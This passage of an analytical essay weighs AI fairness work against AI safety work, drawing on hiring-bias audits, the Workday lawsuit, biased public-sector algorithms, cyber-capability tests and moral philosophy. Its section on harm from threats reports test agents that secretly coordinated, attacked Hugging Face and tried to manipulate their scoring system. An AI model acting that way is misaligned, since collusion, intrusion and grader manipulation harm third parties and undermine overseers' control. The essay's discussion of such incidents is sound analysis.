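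As with American names, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found no significant overall difference in how AI models scored CVs with different Indian surnames. Roy and colleagues gave four models the same CVs under different surnames, some of them common among the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects. Individual scores sometimes differed sharply. One model gave an IT CV 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. For another job, the applicant whose surname was common among the protected groups scored much higher. The researchers picked out these cases afterwards from thousands of scores, so they are examples of instability more than evidence of caste bias.

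### Cues other than names

Even a CV without a name can reveal an applicant's background. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) created 100 nameless CVs for real jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of particular groups. One version might mention Mandarin and a robotics club, and another Tamil and classical Indian dance. The core qualifications stayed the same.

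The tested models could identify the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from markers in the CVs. Across eighteen models, CVs with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men tended to do best, and those of Malay and Indian women worst. In head-to-head comparisons, the best and worst groups' win rates differed by an average of about 6.5 percentage points within each model. Asking the models for a short explanation before their verdict did not reliably reduce the bias.

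Some of this gap may not be bias, since a recruiter might reasonably value a robotics club. Tan and colleagues respond that the groups ranked in a similar order across male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. When they changed only the stated language, the Chinese version won most often in all four models they tried. None of the adverts asked for a particular language, though Mandarin could still be useful in a Singapore office. The CVs also used deliberately stereotyped markers, and Tan and colleagues warn that the gaps measure how vulnerable models are to such cues rather than the extent of real discrimination.

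The wording of the job advert can also matter. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to score from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Women's scores averaged 6.72 when adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 7.53 when they used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Men's scores barely changed. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for a recruitment company, describe this as a penalty for women, but the averages can be read differently, because women scored only 0.13 below men with the competitive wording and 0.42 above them with the collaborative wording.

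The models gave every racial group lower average scores when job adverts asked for a "seamless cultural fit" than when the adverts welcomed diversity. Black candidates' scores fell the most, from 8.45 to 6.25. White candidates' scores fell from 7.16 to 6.16, so they had the lowest average under both kinds of advert. The candidate profiles also stated race and gender outright, which real CVs in many countries do not.

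Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, with the same work history but different names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. However, the male versions also used words such as "decisive" and "technical lead" where the female versions used "empathetic" and "people manager", and an employer might pay those people differently whatever their gender. In a smaller experiment that separated gender from these descriptions, the name, title and pronouns alone made a detectable difference in only some models, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The models also wrote warmer and less forceful recommendations for women, mostly because they echoed the descriptions the researchers had inserted.

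Dialect may be a stronger cue than any of these. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. Vohra and Ravikiran cite the same work as evidence that models respond more favorably to an explicit mention of a group than to an indirect signal of it. If so, a developer could train a model to treat Black names well and still leave it biased against people who write in African American English. The dialect experiments predate the 2026 name audits, so they can't show how strong this effect is in the newest models.

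### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because research teams asked different questions. Gerszberg and colleagues asked the same models three questions about the same CVs. The models generally rated women as better qualified and were more likely to hire them, but most also offered women less money. Researchers would have reported a bias against men if they had asked only about hiring, and against women if they had asked only about pay.

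Results from one model also transfer poorly to another, even when the same company made both. Gao and colleagues found their largest race gap, 3.01 points, in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and no clear race gap in the larger Llama-3.3-70B, although it did favour women. Some hiring tools use a different kind of model from chatbots, one that turns CVs and job adverts into lists of numbers and looks for close matches. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) audited models of this kind and found that they favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons.

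The format of a request can also affect a model's choices. In the rankings that Vohra and Ravikiran collected, being first on the list was an advantage. Roy and colleagues found the opposite in four other models, which all chose the stronger of two CVs far more often when it came second. Two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. Realistic detail may matter too. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions to be fair stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Most audits use short prompts, which could miss such gaps.

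Auditors can also mislead themselves. In a side experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran at first saw ratings for Black applicants fall by 0.32 points when they reworded the instructions. The difference came from the sample, in which the two groups had not received the same applications. Correcting for this shrank it to 0.01.

An employer therefore learns little about its own software from a general finding that language models are or are not biased. It would need to test the tool it bought, using its own job adverts and settings, for bias in response to more than one kind of cue.

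### How persistent the bias is

Discrimination by human employers has changed little over the decades that researchers have measured it, but a particular bias in AI models can change within a few years. In OpenAI's models, the race gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and had almost vanished by 2026. However, some later models overshot zero, and others that treat names evenly may still respond to languages or dialects. Premise 1 is accurate if it means that researchers who look widely enough will keep finding some bias, but the evidence is against it if it means that effort can't reduce a particular bias.

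The evidence on names supports Premise 2 most strongly. Eleven of the thirteen later models that Gao and colleagues tested had a race gap, in either direction, smaller than the 1.6 points they give for human employers. Even GPT-3.5-turbo's gap looks similar to the employers' if the human gap is really 2.1 points.

But percentage points can mislead when success rates differ. A gap of 3.2 points gave White applicants a 50% advantage in Boston and Chicago, where callbacks were rare, but the same gap would be an advantage of about 6% where a model shortlists more than half of all applicants. Gao and colleagues also did not give their applications to human recruiters, so they compared models and people across two separate experiments. There is no such comparison for cultural markers, because Tan and colleagues did not ask recruiters to choose between the same CVs. Singapore's employers might be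 more or less biased than the models.

The comparison may also differ outside hiring. Gao and colleagues cite a study of credit markets by Fuster and colleagues (2022), who found that machine learning made predictions more accurate but widened disparities between racial groups, because accuracy improved unevenly.

### Whether equal average bias does equal harm

Even if hiring software makes mistakes only as often as managers do, it could do more harm, because many employers may use the same model. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one in five good applicants. If their managers make mistakes independently, a good applicant who applies to all five has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If the employers share a model that judges a given CV the same way each time, that chance is one in five. The total number of mistakes is the same, but the shared model's mistakes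 all fall on the same people, who may be unable to find work anywhere. Computer scientists call this dependence on one system algorithmic monoculture.

Real hiring falls between the two cases. Managers share prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent, and an applicant with a Black name may face the same bias at many companies even if none of them use software. Employers who use the same model advertise different jobs and give it different instructions, so it will not always make the same mistakes. Measuring the extra harm would require following the same applicants across many employers, which the name audits did not do.

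An average can also conceal harm to individuals. Even in the steadiest of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested, changing the name changed the decision in 547 of the 24,024 pairs. Most of those changes cancelled out between the groups, so they barely affect the measured bias. But some applicants would still have missed an interview because of their names.

Recruiters usually make the final decision, but their oversight may be a weak safeguard against AI bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which 528 people screened CVs with the help of a simulated AI whose recommendations favoured some races over others. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the AI was moderately biased.

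But shared software also makes bias easier to find and correct. Researchers can send a model tens of thousands of test applications without taking up recruiters' time, and repeat the test after each update. A developer who finds a fault can then correct it for every customer at once, while retraining the managers of 108 companies would take much longer. When many employers use the same model, an uncorrected bias does more damage, but a successful correction also does more good. An update can also spread a new bias to every customer if the developer overcorrects or doesn't test it.

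### The lawsuit against Workday

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California is now considering whether applicants to many different employers can jointly challenge one company's software. Derek Mobley sued the hiring software company Workday in February 2023, alleging that its recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability. Four other applicants, all over forty, joined him. According to the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, they say they each applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were rejected almost every time, without an interview.

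On 16 May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), she found the applicants "alike in the central way that matters" because Workday's sorting and ranking of applicants amounted to a unified policy. Her reasoning is close to the argument about repeated mistakes. In June 2026, Lin also let claims under California law continue. Lawyers at Duane Morris say this was not a final ruling on the merits.

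Workday replied on 10 November 2026. It asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes that could include millions of applicants (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions. Two companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and each customer chooses whether to enable them and how to configure them. Workday also says that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silences from employers that had enabled these features and employers that had enabled none of them.

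If Workday is right about how much its customers' settings differ, an applicant is less likely to face the same mistake at different employers. But a single audit or correction would also cover fewer employers. A representative sample would allow a more informative comparison between employers than the plaintiffs' own accounts do.

The case also shows how hard it can be to test a system already in use. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged do not include it. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

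## Comparing how much good each kind of work does

Premise 3 concerns how much harm each project would prevent for the same money, so even a perfect measurement of bias in hiring software would not be enough for the official to choose between funding the audit and the cyberattack tests.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* uses the effective altruists' test of whether a problem is big, neglected and solvable. Effective altruists call these qualities scale, neglectedness and tractability. To make the test exact, write each as a fraction and multiply them:

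good done per extra pound = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra pounds).

The fractions stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The middle terms cancel, leaving the marginal value of a pound.

Suppose a disease takes away 10 million years of healthy life, governments spend £100 million on it, and each 1% increase in spending solves 0.1% of the problem. Another £1 million is a 1% increase, so it saves 10,000 years of healthy life. If governments already spent £1 billion, the same £1 million would be only a 0.1% increase and would save 1,000 years. The disease is equally bad in both cases, but extra money does ten times as much good when the disease is more neglected.

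Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first. But it can mislead, since a field may be neglected because nobody knows what would help. Tractability is the hardest part to estimate, but an argument that a problem is huge and neglected is incomplete unless it also shows that more work would help.

Projects within one field also differ greatly in how much good they do. In the data on health treatments that 80,000 Hours cites, the most effective treatments did about ten times as much good per dollar as the average and sixty times as much as the median. If AI projects vary even half as much, an excellent bias audit could do more good than a mediocre safety project, even if premise 3 is true on average.

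### How much harm biased systems have done

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Health systems applied programs of this type to about 200 million people a year. The one in the study predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that the most expensive patients were the sickest. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. The program therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

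The study used records from nearly 50,000 patients at one large hospital. At the score that triggered automatic referral for extra care, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of these referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%. After the study appeared, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the program, to show that the program did not discriminate or to stop using it.

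Advocates of fairness work often quote the figure of 200 million, which counts everyone such programs scored. Most of those people would not have qualified for extra care anyway. Obermeyer and colleagues measured who qualified, not how many people became sicker or died for lack of help, so the total harm is unknown.

The damage from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is easier to see. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. Early estimates put the number of victims at roughly 26,000, and the count has since grown well past that. From 2013 the authority used a risk-scoring model to help decide whose claims to check. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. Parents lost homes, jobs and marriages.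 Courts placed more than a thousand children from affected families in care, though it is unclear how many of those placements the scandal caused. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered each wronged family at least €30,000. Compensation has since cost billions of euros.

However, bias in the model caused only part of this. As officials applied the rules, a family could lose its entire allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Officials also singled out some nationalities for investigation without using software. A model that ignored nationality would have spread the accusations more evenly, but it might not have made them fewer or less ruinous.

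### How much harm threats could do

The clearest recent evidence on cyberattacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated computer networks. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network, which its designers had built without a deliberate way in.

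The institute and a security firm had spent five months building that network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing, and one run needed just over five hours and $50, so a criminal gang could afford many runs.

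The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. The result is strong evidence that attacks on well-protected companies are becoming cheap, but it doesn't show how many attacks there will be or how much damage they will do.

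A real break-in had happened that July, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, on a difficult cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigation's three members, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents kept working together after finding the test's answers, and tried to understand and manipulate the system that would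 score them.

People at OpenAI lost control of their own software, so this kind of threat is no longer purely hypothetical. But the incident was a break-in at a technology company, which is far less serious than an attack on a power grid. The investigators had only six days and relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack, to read the records.

The official has to rely on forecasts to judge what might come next. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. "Superforecasters", people with unusually accurate prediction records, said 70%, and the general public said 35%. The threshold is low, however. An accident that killed 50 people would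 be terrible, but it might well do less harm overall than the Dutch scandal.

Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The panel's median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. The extra $24 billion a year would be a serious harm. But many panellists expected deception to drive the losses, and testing whether a model can break into networks would do little to stop fraud.

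So if the official counts only harms like these, threats are not obviously larger in scale than bias. They are clearly larger only if the official also counts much bigger catastrophes. The same experts gave a median 10% chance, if progress is rapid, that an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period before 2100. If progress is slow, they put the chance at 2%. A tenth of today's population is about 800 million people, so even the lower forecast implies at least 16 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability).

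### Estimates of extinction risk

The best-known figures on extinction come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that it randomly assigned researchers to one of three versions of the question, and that the median for each version was either 5% or 10%.

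Individual estimates vary far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at below 0.01%, Hinton at 10–20%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade alone at more than 10%.

Specialists who compare their reasons at length still disagree about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other.

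Estimates also depend on who is sampled. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are more worried than most. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk*, the median audience member began the evening with an estimate between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median.

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that none of these percentages is based on data, and that putting a number on a guess gives it false authority. She is right that nobody can calculate the risk from past extinctions. But an official who ignores the risk is in effect estimating it at zero, and that estimate can't be calculated from past extinctions either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* acknowledges that there is no objective probability but still treats expert estimates as an input to decisions. That seems reasonable as long as the decision doesn't depend on which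 expert one asks.

Franzen (2026) argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that extinction is unlikely because an AI clever enough to destroy humanity would also be clever enough to value it, and because people could fight back with equally powerful AIs. The first reason is weak, since plenty of clever people have had terrible aims. Franzen worries more about people using AI to hurt each other and favours political and industry cooperation on security.

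### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone alive. With 8 billion people, that is 80 million expected deaths, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. If a public body spent a sum on safety work that cut the risk from 1% to 0.999%, it would save 80,000 expected lives. If each person would otherwise have lived another 40 years, that is 3.2 million life-years. Suppose the same money spent on reducing bias would do as much good as saving 200,000 life-years. Safety work would then do sixteen times as much good.

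But if the money cut the risk by only 0.001% of its value, safety work would save 800 expected lives, or 32,000 life-years, and fairness work would do about six times as much good. The two would do equal good if the safety spending cut the risk by 0.00625% of its value, or one part in 16,000.

This calculation counts only people alive today, so an official can prefer safety work without accepting longtermism, the view that helping future generations is a key moral priority. Longtermists would value safety work much more. 80,000 Hours points out that a nuclear war that killed everyone would be only about 1% worse than one that killed 99% of people if we count only the living, but vastly worse if we also count everyone who might have been born later. Even a longtermist needs to estimate tractability, though, because spending that does nothing to reduce the risk saves none of those future people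 either.

The figure of 200,000 life-years for fairness work also needs checking. If the Dutch scandal harmed each of 26,000 parents as much as losing three healthy years would (another invented figure), the total harm was 78,000 life-years, and the project in the example would have to prevent more than two such scandals. According to 80,000 Hours, the best health charities can save a child's life for about $3,000. With $10 million they could save some 3,300 children, or about 200,000 life-years if each child lived another 60 years. If the budget in the example is $10 million, the fairness project would have to do as much good as some of the most effective charities anyone has found, and few hiring audits are likely to do that. Some people also reject converting a lost job or a false accusation into life-years at all.

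### Unstable probabilities

The example assumed a 1% risk of extinction. With other starting risks, and the same 200,000 life-years for fairness work, the break-even point moves:

| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths | Share of the risk that the money must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 80 million | 0.00625% |
| 0.12% | 9.6 million | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 0.6% |

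The top row uses the worried group's estimate from the adversarial collaboration, and the third row uses the sceptics'. Both groups were estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, which would not necessarily kill everyone, so the table probably overstates the deaths either group expected.

Someone who accepts the 20% estimate can prefer the safety project if it removes about three millionths of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% needs it to remove about one part in 160, which is a lot for a single grant. Two officials who agree on how effective the project is could therefore rank it differently if their estimates of the risk differ.

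In absolute terms, however, the money has to lower the chance of extinction by the same amount in every row, about one in 1.6 million. A high estimate of the total risk strengthens the case for safety work only if a larger risk is also easier to reduce, which it may not be. If AI is very likely to kill everyone because it is nearly impossible to control, a grant achieves almost nothing.

### Small chances of vast harms

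At the break-even point, the safety project has a one in 1.6 million chance of saving 8 billion people. The calculation treats that as equal to saving 5,000 people for certain. Many people find this hard to accept, because the official who funds the project will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

One reply is that small contributions add up. If 16,000 projects each removed 0.00625% of the original risk, together they would remove all of it. A government that rejected every project because each one contributed so little would leave all of the risk in place. Governments already accept this reasoning when they require airliner inspections, even though no single inspection is likely to prevent a crash.

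The comparison with airliners has a weakness. Regulators can count crashes over millions of flights and see whether inspections help, but extinction happens once or not at all, and nobody could detect a change of one in 1.6 million in its probability. An official who compares many uncertain projects and picks the one with the highest estimate will also tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. 80,000 Hours says this happened with the data on health treatments that inspired its founding, which overstated the effectiveness of the top treatment because the analysts had made mistakes. The best treatments stayed at the top after the correction, but health economists had controlled trials to check against, and safety researchers have nothing similar for extinction.

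A cautious official can allow for this. Suppose the safety project in the example has some chance of cutting the risk by 0.1% of its value, and otherwise has no effect. It then does more good than the fairness project if that chance is more than 6.25%, or one in sixteen. If the official thinks the chance is one in a hundred, the expected cut is 0.001%, and the fairness project does more good.

The project could also backfire. If it has a 10% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1% of its value and a 5% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected cut is 0.005%. That is just below the break-even point, even though the project is twice as likely to help as to harm. These chances are also guesses, but an official can investigate them by asking how the project is supposed to work.

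### Whether safety work reduces the risk

AISI's cyberattack tests found that a model can break into a protected network, but this finding prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. For example, the developer could strengthen the model's safeguards, or hospitals could repair their networks sooner than they otherwise would have. After the December results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences. Nobody yet knows how many did so or how many attacks that will prevent.

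The official should also ask what would have happened without the money. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model, and AISI's results supported that rating. An independent check is valuable when a company has reasons to understate a danger, but it adds less when the company has already announced the danger.

The Hugging Face investigation gives reason to doubt one common kind of safety work, making test environments more secure. Axios quotes Cotra's view that focusing only on this is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes. She wants research into why models are motivated to cheat, and common rules for all developers. If she is right, a grant for more secure test environments would help for a few months, while research into motivation might have longer-lasting benefits but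 could also fail completely.

Some safety work may add to the danger. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which brings in money for building stronger models. Published tests can show attackers what is possible. Defenders of the work answer that developers would build stronger models anyway, so it is better for developers to be able to control those models. Each view could be right about different projects.

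We can also estimate tractability from the field as a whole. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, the parts of safety work that try to give AI systems the right aims and keep them under human authority. If these people together remove a tenth of the risk over their careers, each removes 0.01% of it on average. That is above the break-even point in the original example, if the money there would pay for one career. But the tenth is a guess, and the next person to join will probably achieve less than the average.

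The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes that the conditions that could trigger an AI catastrophe are not yet well understood. By contrast, misuse of AI and failures in critical systems already do harm, so the effect of work on misuse is easier to measure. An argument for safety work can go wrong by using extinction to estimate the scale of the problem and cybersecurity to estimate its tractability. Testing whether a model can attack a hospital may well reduce attacks on hospitals, but the official can't count a share of 8 billion lives among the test's benefits unless the test also makes extinction less likely.

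### Whether fairness work reduces discrimination

The health program is the best case for fairness work. After finding the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company that made the program to change what it predicted, from cost alone to a combination of cost and health. They tested the new version on data from 3.7 million patients. Under the original version, Black patients had more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score, and the new version reduced that gap by 84%. Many hospitals used the program, and the change required no new invention.

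But the 84% is a reduction in a statistic, and patients benefit only if hospitals use the new version, the patients it selects enrol, and the extra care makes them healthier. If the number of places is fixed, each Black patient who gains one displaces somebody else, so the benefit is the difference between what the place does for the sicker patient and what it would have done for the other. The correction is still just as fair, but the official can't estimate its benefit by multiplying 84% by 200 million people.

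In the Dutch case, journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament exposed the scandal after years of parents' complaints. The data protection authority later found that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million. If an auditor had examined the risk model in 2013, the tax authority might have removed nationality from it years earlier. But saving the families would also have required changing how officials recovered the money. Narayanan's criticism that fairness research is too narrow applies here.

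The evidence on hiring is also mixed. No study has established how much fairness researchers contributed to the change in how language models treat names. Another audit may find nothing wrong, or a bias that nobody had looked for. Its expected benefit depends on how likely it is to find a fault, how many applicants the fault affects, and whether the employer or developer will act on it.

Both kinds of work depend on somebody responding to what researchers find, but fairness researchers can often check whether their correction worked. Obermeyer and colleagues could rerun the program and count the results. Safety researchers can test a model's cyber safeguards in the same way, but they can't measure how much the model adds to the risk of a world-ending catastrophe. Because fairness work is easier to measure, mistakes about its value are easier to catch, but this doesn't make the work more effective.

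### Money and staff

Premise 3 also relies on the claim that safety work is more neglected. The 80,000 Hours estimate of 1,000 people is small for a problem that could be so large, and the organisation puts the number for many other risks from AI in the tens. But no comparable count exists for fairness work. Its researchers are spread across computer science, law, sociology and medicine, and many spend only part of their time on AI. Companies that build AI employ people in both fields but rarely publish how many.

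The funding figures are no better. In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, including work to protect people from discrimination. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, invited proposals for technical safety research and said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months. These announcements cover different periods, and the foundations' pledge also covered work on democracy, labour and other subjects. Neither includes spending by governments and companies. Any claim that one field receives several times as much as the other is therefore a guess or is based on only some of the funders.

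How neglected a field looks also depends on where one draws its boundary. The 1,000 people work on alignment and control, while the official is considering tests for cyberattacks. Millions of people work in cybersecurity, and many of them would defend hospital networks even without AI safety research. Fairness work is similarly close to that of lawyers and equality agencies, who deal with discrimination of every kind. In both cases, the relevant number of people is much smaller than the neighbouring profession, because few security specialists know how to test an AI model and few employment lawyers know how to audit one.

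These specialists' access to systems and data also matters. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its release and with its safeguards off, which very few organisations could have arranged. A university team can send invented CVs to a public language model for a modest sum, but it would need an employer's or vendor's help to examine a hiring system already in use. An official whose staff can test unreleased models, or can legally compel employers to hand over hiring data, may do the most good by funding work that hardly anyone else could do.

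## Whether discrimination can be weighed against catastrophe

The expected-value calculation converts lost jobs and lost lives into the same unit, adds up the losses of different people and multiplies them by probabilities. Some critics of premise 3 would change only the figures in this calculation. Others think nobody should weigh discrimination against catastrophe this way, or that the wrong people are doing the weighing.

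### Equal treatment as a right

Suppose employers and officials owe each person equal treatment regardless of race or sex, and benefits to other people can't make up for breaking this duty. Then an official who lets a large enough gain in safety outweigh discrimination seems to treat a right as just another interest to be weighed. If so, the official should reject the view that reducing bias in AI matters less than reducing its threats.

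Contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, supports this argument. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, people can object to how a principle treats them as well as to what they lose under it. The victim of a racist principle can complain that it gives weight to a distinction that should not count. So a woman whom hiring software rejects because of her sex has a complaint even if she finds a better job the next day, although a calculation in life-years would show no harm to her.

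The duty not to discriminate falls on whoever makes the hiring decision. An employer that knows its software marks women down can't excuse itself by donating to safety research. A charity that pays for cyberattack tests discriminates against nobody, and has no more duty to fund a hiring audit than a cancer charity has. A government, however, must enforce equality law and keep its own systems fair, which the Dutch tax authority failed to do. But a duty to protect a right does not determine how much a government should spend on protecting it. Murder also violates a right, for example, and no government spends its whole budget on the police.

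Threats can also violate rights. Contractualists regard torture as much worse than an equally painful lightning strike, because another person inflicts the torture. By the same reasoning, patients who die because a criminal gang has shut down their hospital suffer a wrong as well as a misfortune. Both of the official's projects therefore protect rights, so the objection gives no reason to choose one over the other. It does rule out some reasons for choosing. For example, an official who put bias last because most of its victims were foreigners would be discriminating against them.

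### Priority to the worse off

A benefit may matter more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If so, and if discrimination mostly hurts people who already have less, the calculation undervalues fairness work. The BMJ essay similarly calls for ensuring that people alive now can lead minimally good lives, and says that ethics "is about more than doing the math".

The philosopher Derek Parfit supported this kind of priority with two cases. In the first, a woman called Blue will suffer 100 days of pain and many other people will suffer 10 days each. We can spare either Blue or all the others. Sparing the others would prevent more pain in total, but Parfit thought most of us would spare Blue. In the second, everyone faces 100 days of pain, and we can spare Blue all of hers or spare everyone 10 days. Favouring Blue now seems wrong, although she would gain just as much as in the first case.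 Parfit explained this by saying that Blue had a special claim only when she was worse off than the others.

However, a catastrophe would probably hurt disadvantaged people most, since they have the least to fall back on, and one that killed everyone would kill them too. In the invented example, safety work did sixteen times as much good as fairness work. Suppose a fifth of the population is disadvantaged, the official counts each of their life-years three times, and the fairness project helps nobody else. The fairness project's value then triples, while the safety project's rises by 40%, because a fifth of the people it protects now count three times. Safety work still does about seven and a half times as much good. Even if the official counted only disadvantaged people, safety work would do about three times as much good.

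Priority matters more when the group is small or the projects are close in value. If the group were a twentieth of the population, an official who counted only its members would narrowly prefer the fairness project. But people who face a large risk of catastrophe may also have a claim to priority. Curran (2025) notes in *Longtermism and aggregation* that they can expect to be badly off, which might give extra weight to helping them.

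Not every bias in AI falls on the worse off. Several recent language models slightly favour Black names over White ones. Priority to the worse off gives little reason to correct that bias, so someone who objects to it has to appeal to the right to equal treatment.

### Adding up small harms and small risks

Scanlon's best-known example, quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006), is about whether many people's smaller complaints can add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint. Equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on Jones, a worker. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. The station must interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes to free him. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if the station waits. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching,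 because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

Writing during the 2006 World Cup, Bertram doubted that most people would agree. Those who do agree need not reject totals altogether, since many rule consequentialists, who judge rules by their overall results, would also rescue Jones.

Few philosophers conclude that the number of people harmed never matters. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, defends a compromise based on the work of Alex Voorhoeve. On this view, a smaller harm counts against a greater one only if a person may avoid the smaller harm rather than save somebody else from the greater one. No number of headaches can outweigh a death, because you must put up with a headache to save a stranger's life. But you may refuse to give up your legs to save a stranger, so a death can be outweighed if enough people would lose their legs.

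Under this test, no number of lost job interviews can outweigh one certain death, because someone who sees a child drowning on the way to an interview must stop and help. But some of the Dutch parents lost their homes, their marriages and their children. Few people think anyone must give all that up for a stranger, so many losses of that kind might outweigh a death. Even philosophers who refuse to add harms across people can add up small harms to the same person. If the same software rejects an applicant at every employer, for example, that applicant may lose a career.

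A grant for safety work usually removes a small part of a risk, though, and rarely prevents a certain death. Curran imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, each of whom has a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that risk, saving fifty lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment. Curran argues that people who object to adding up small complaints must still choose the treatment.

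She reaches this result in two ways. If Arthur compares people's prospects in advance, each patient stands to gain almost certain survival, while each citizen stands to gain only a one-in-two-million cut in the chance of dying. We think a passer-by must cross a road to help a choking child, even at a tiny risk of being killed by a car. A claim to be spared such a tiny risk is therefore too weak to count against a patient's claim to live.

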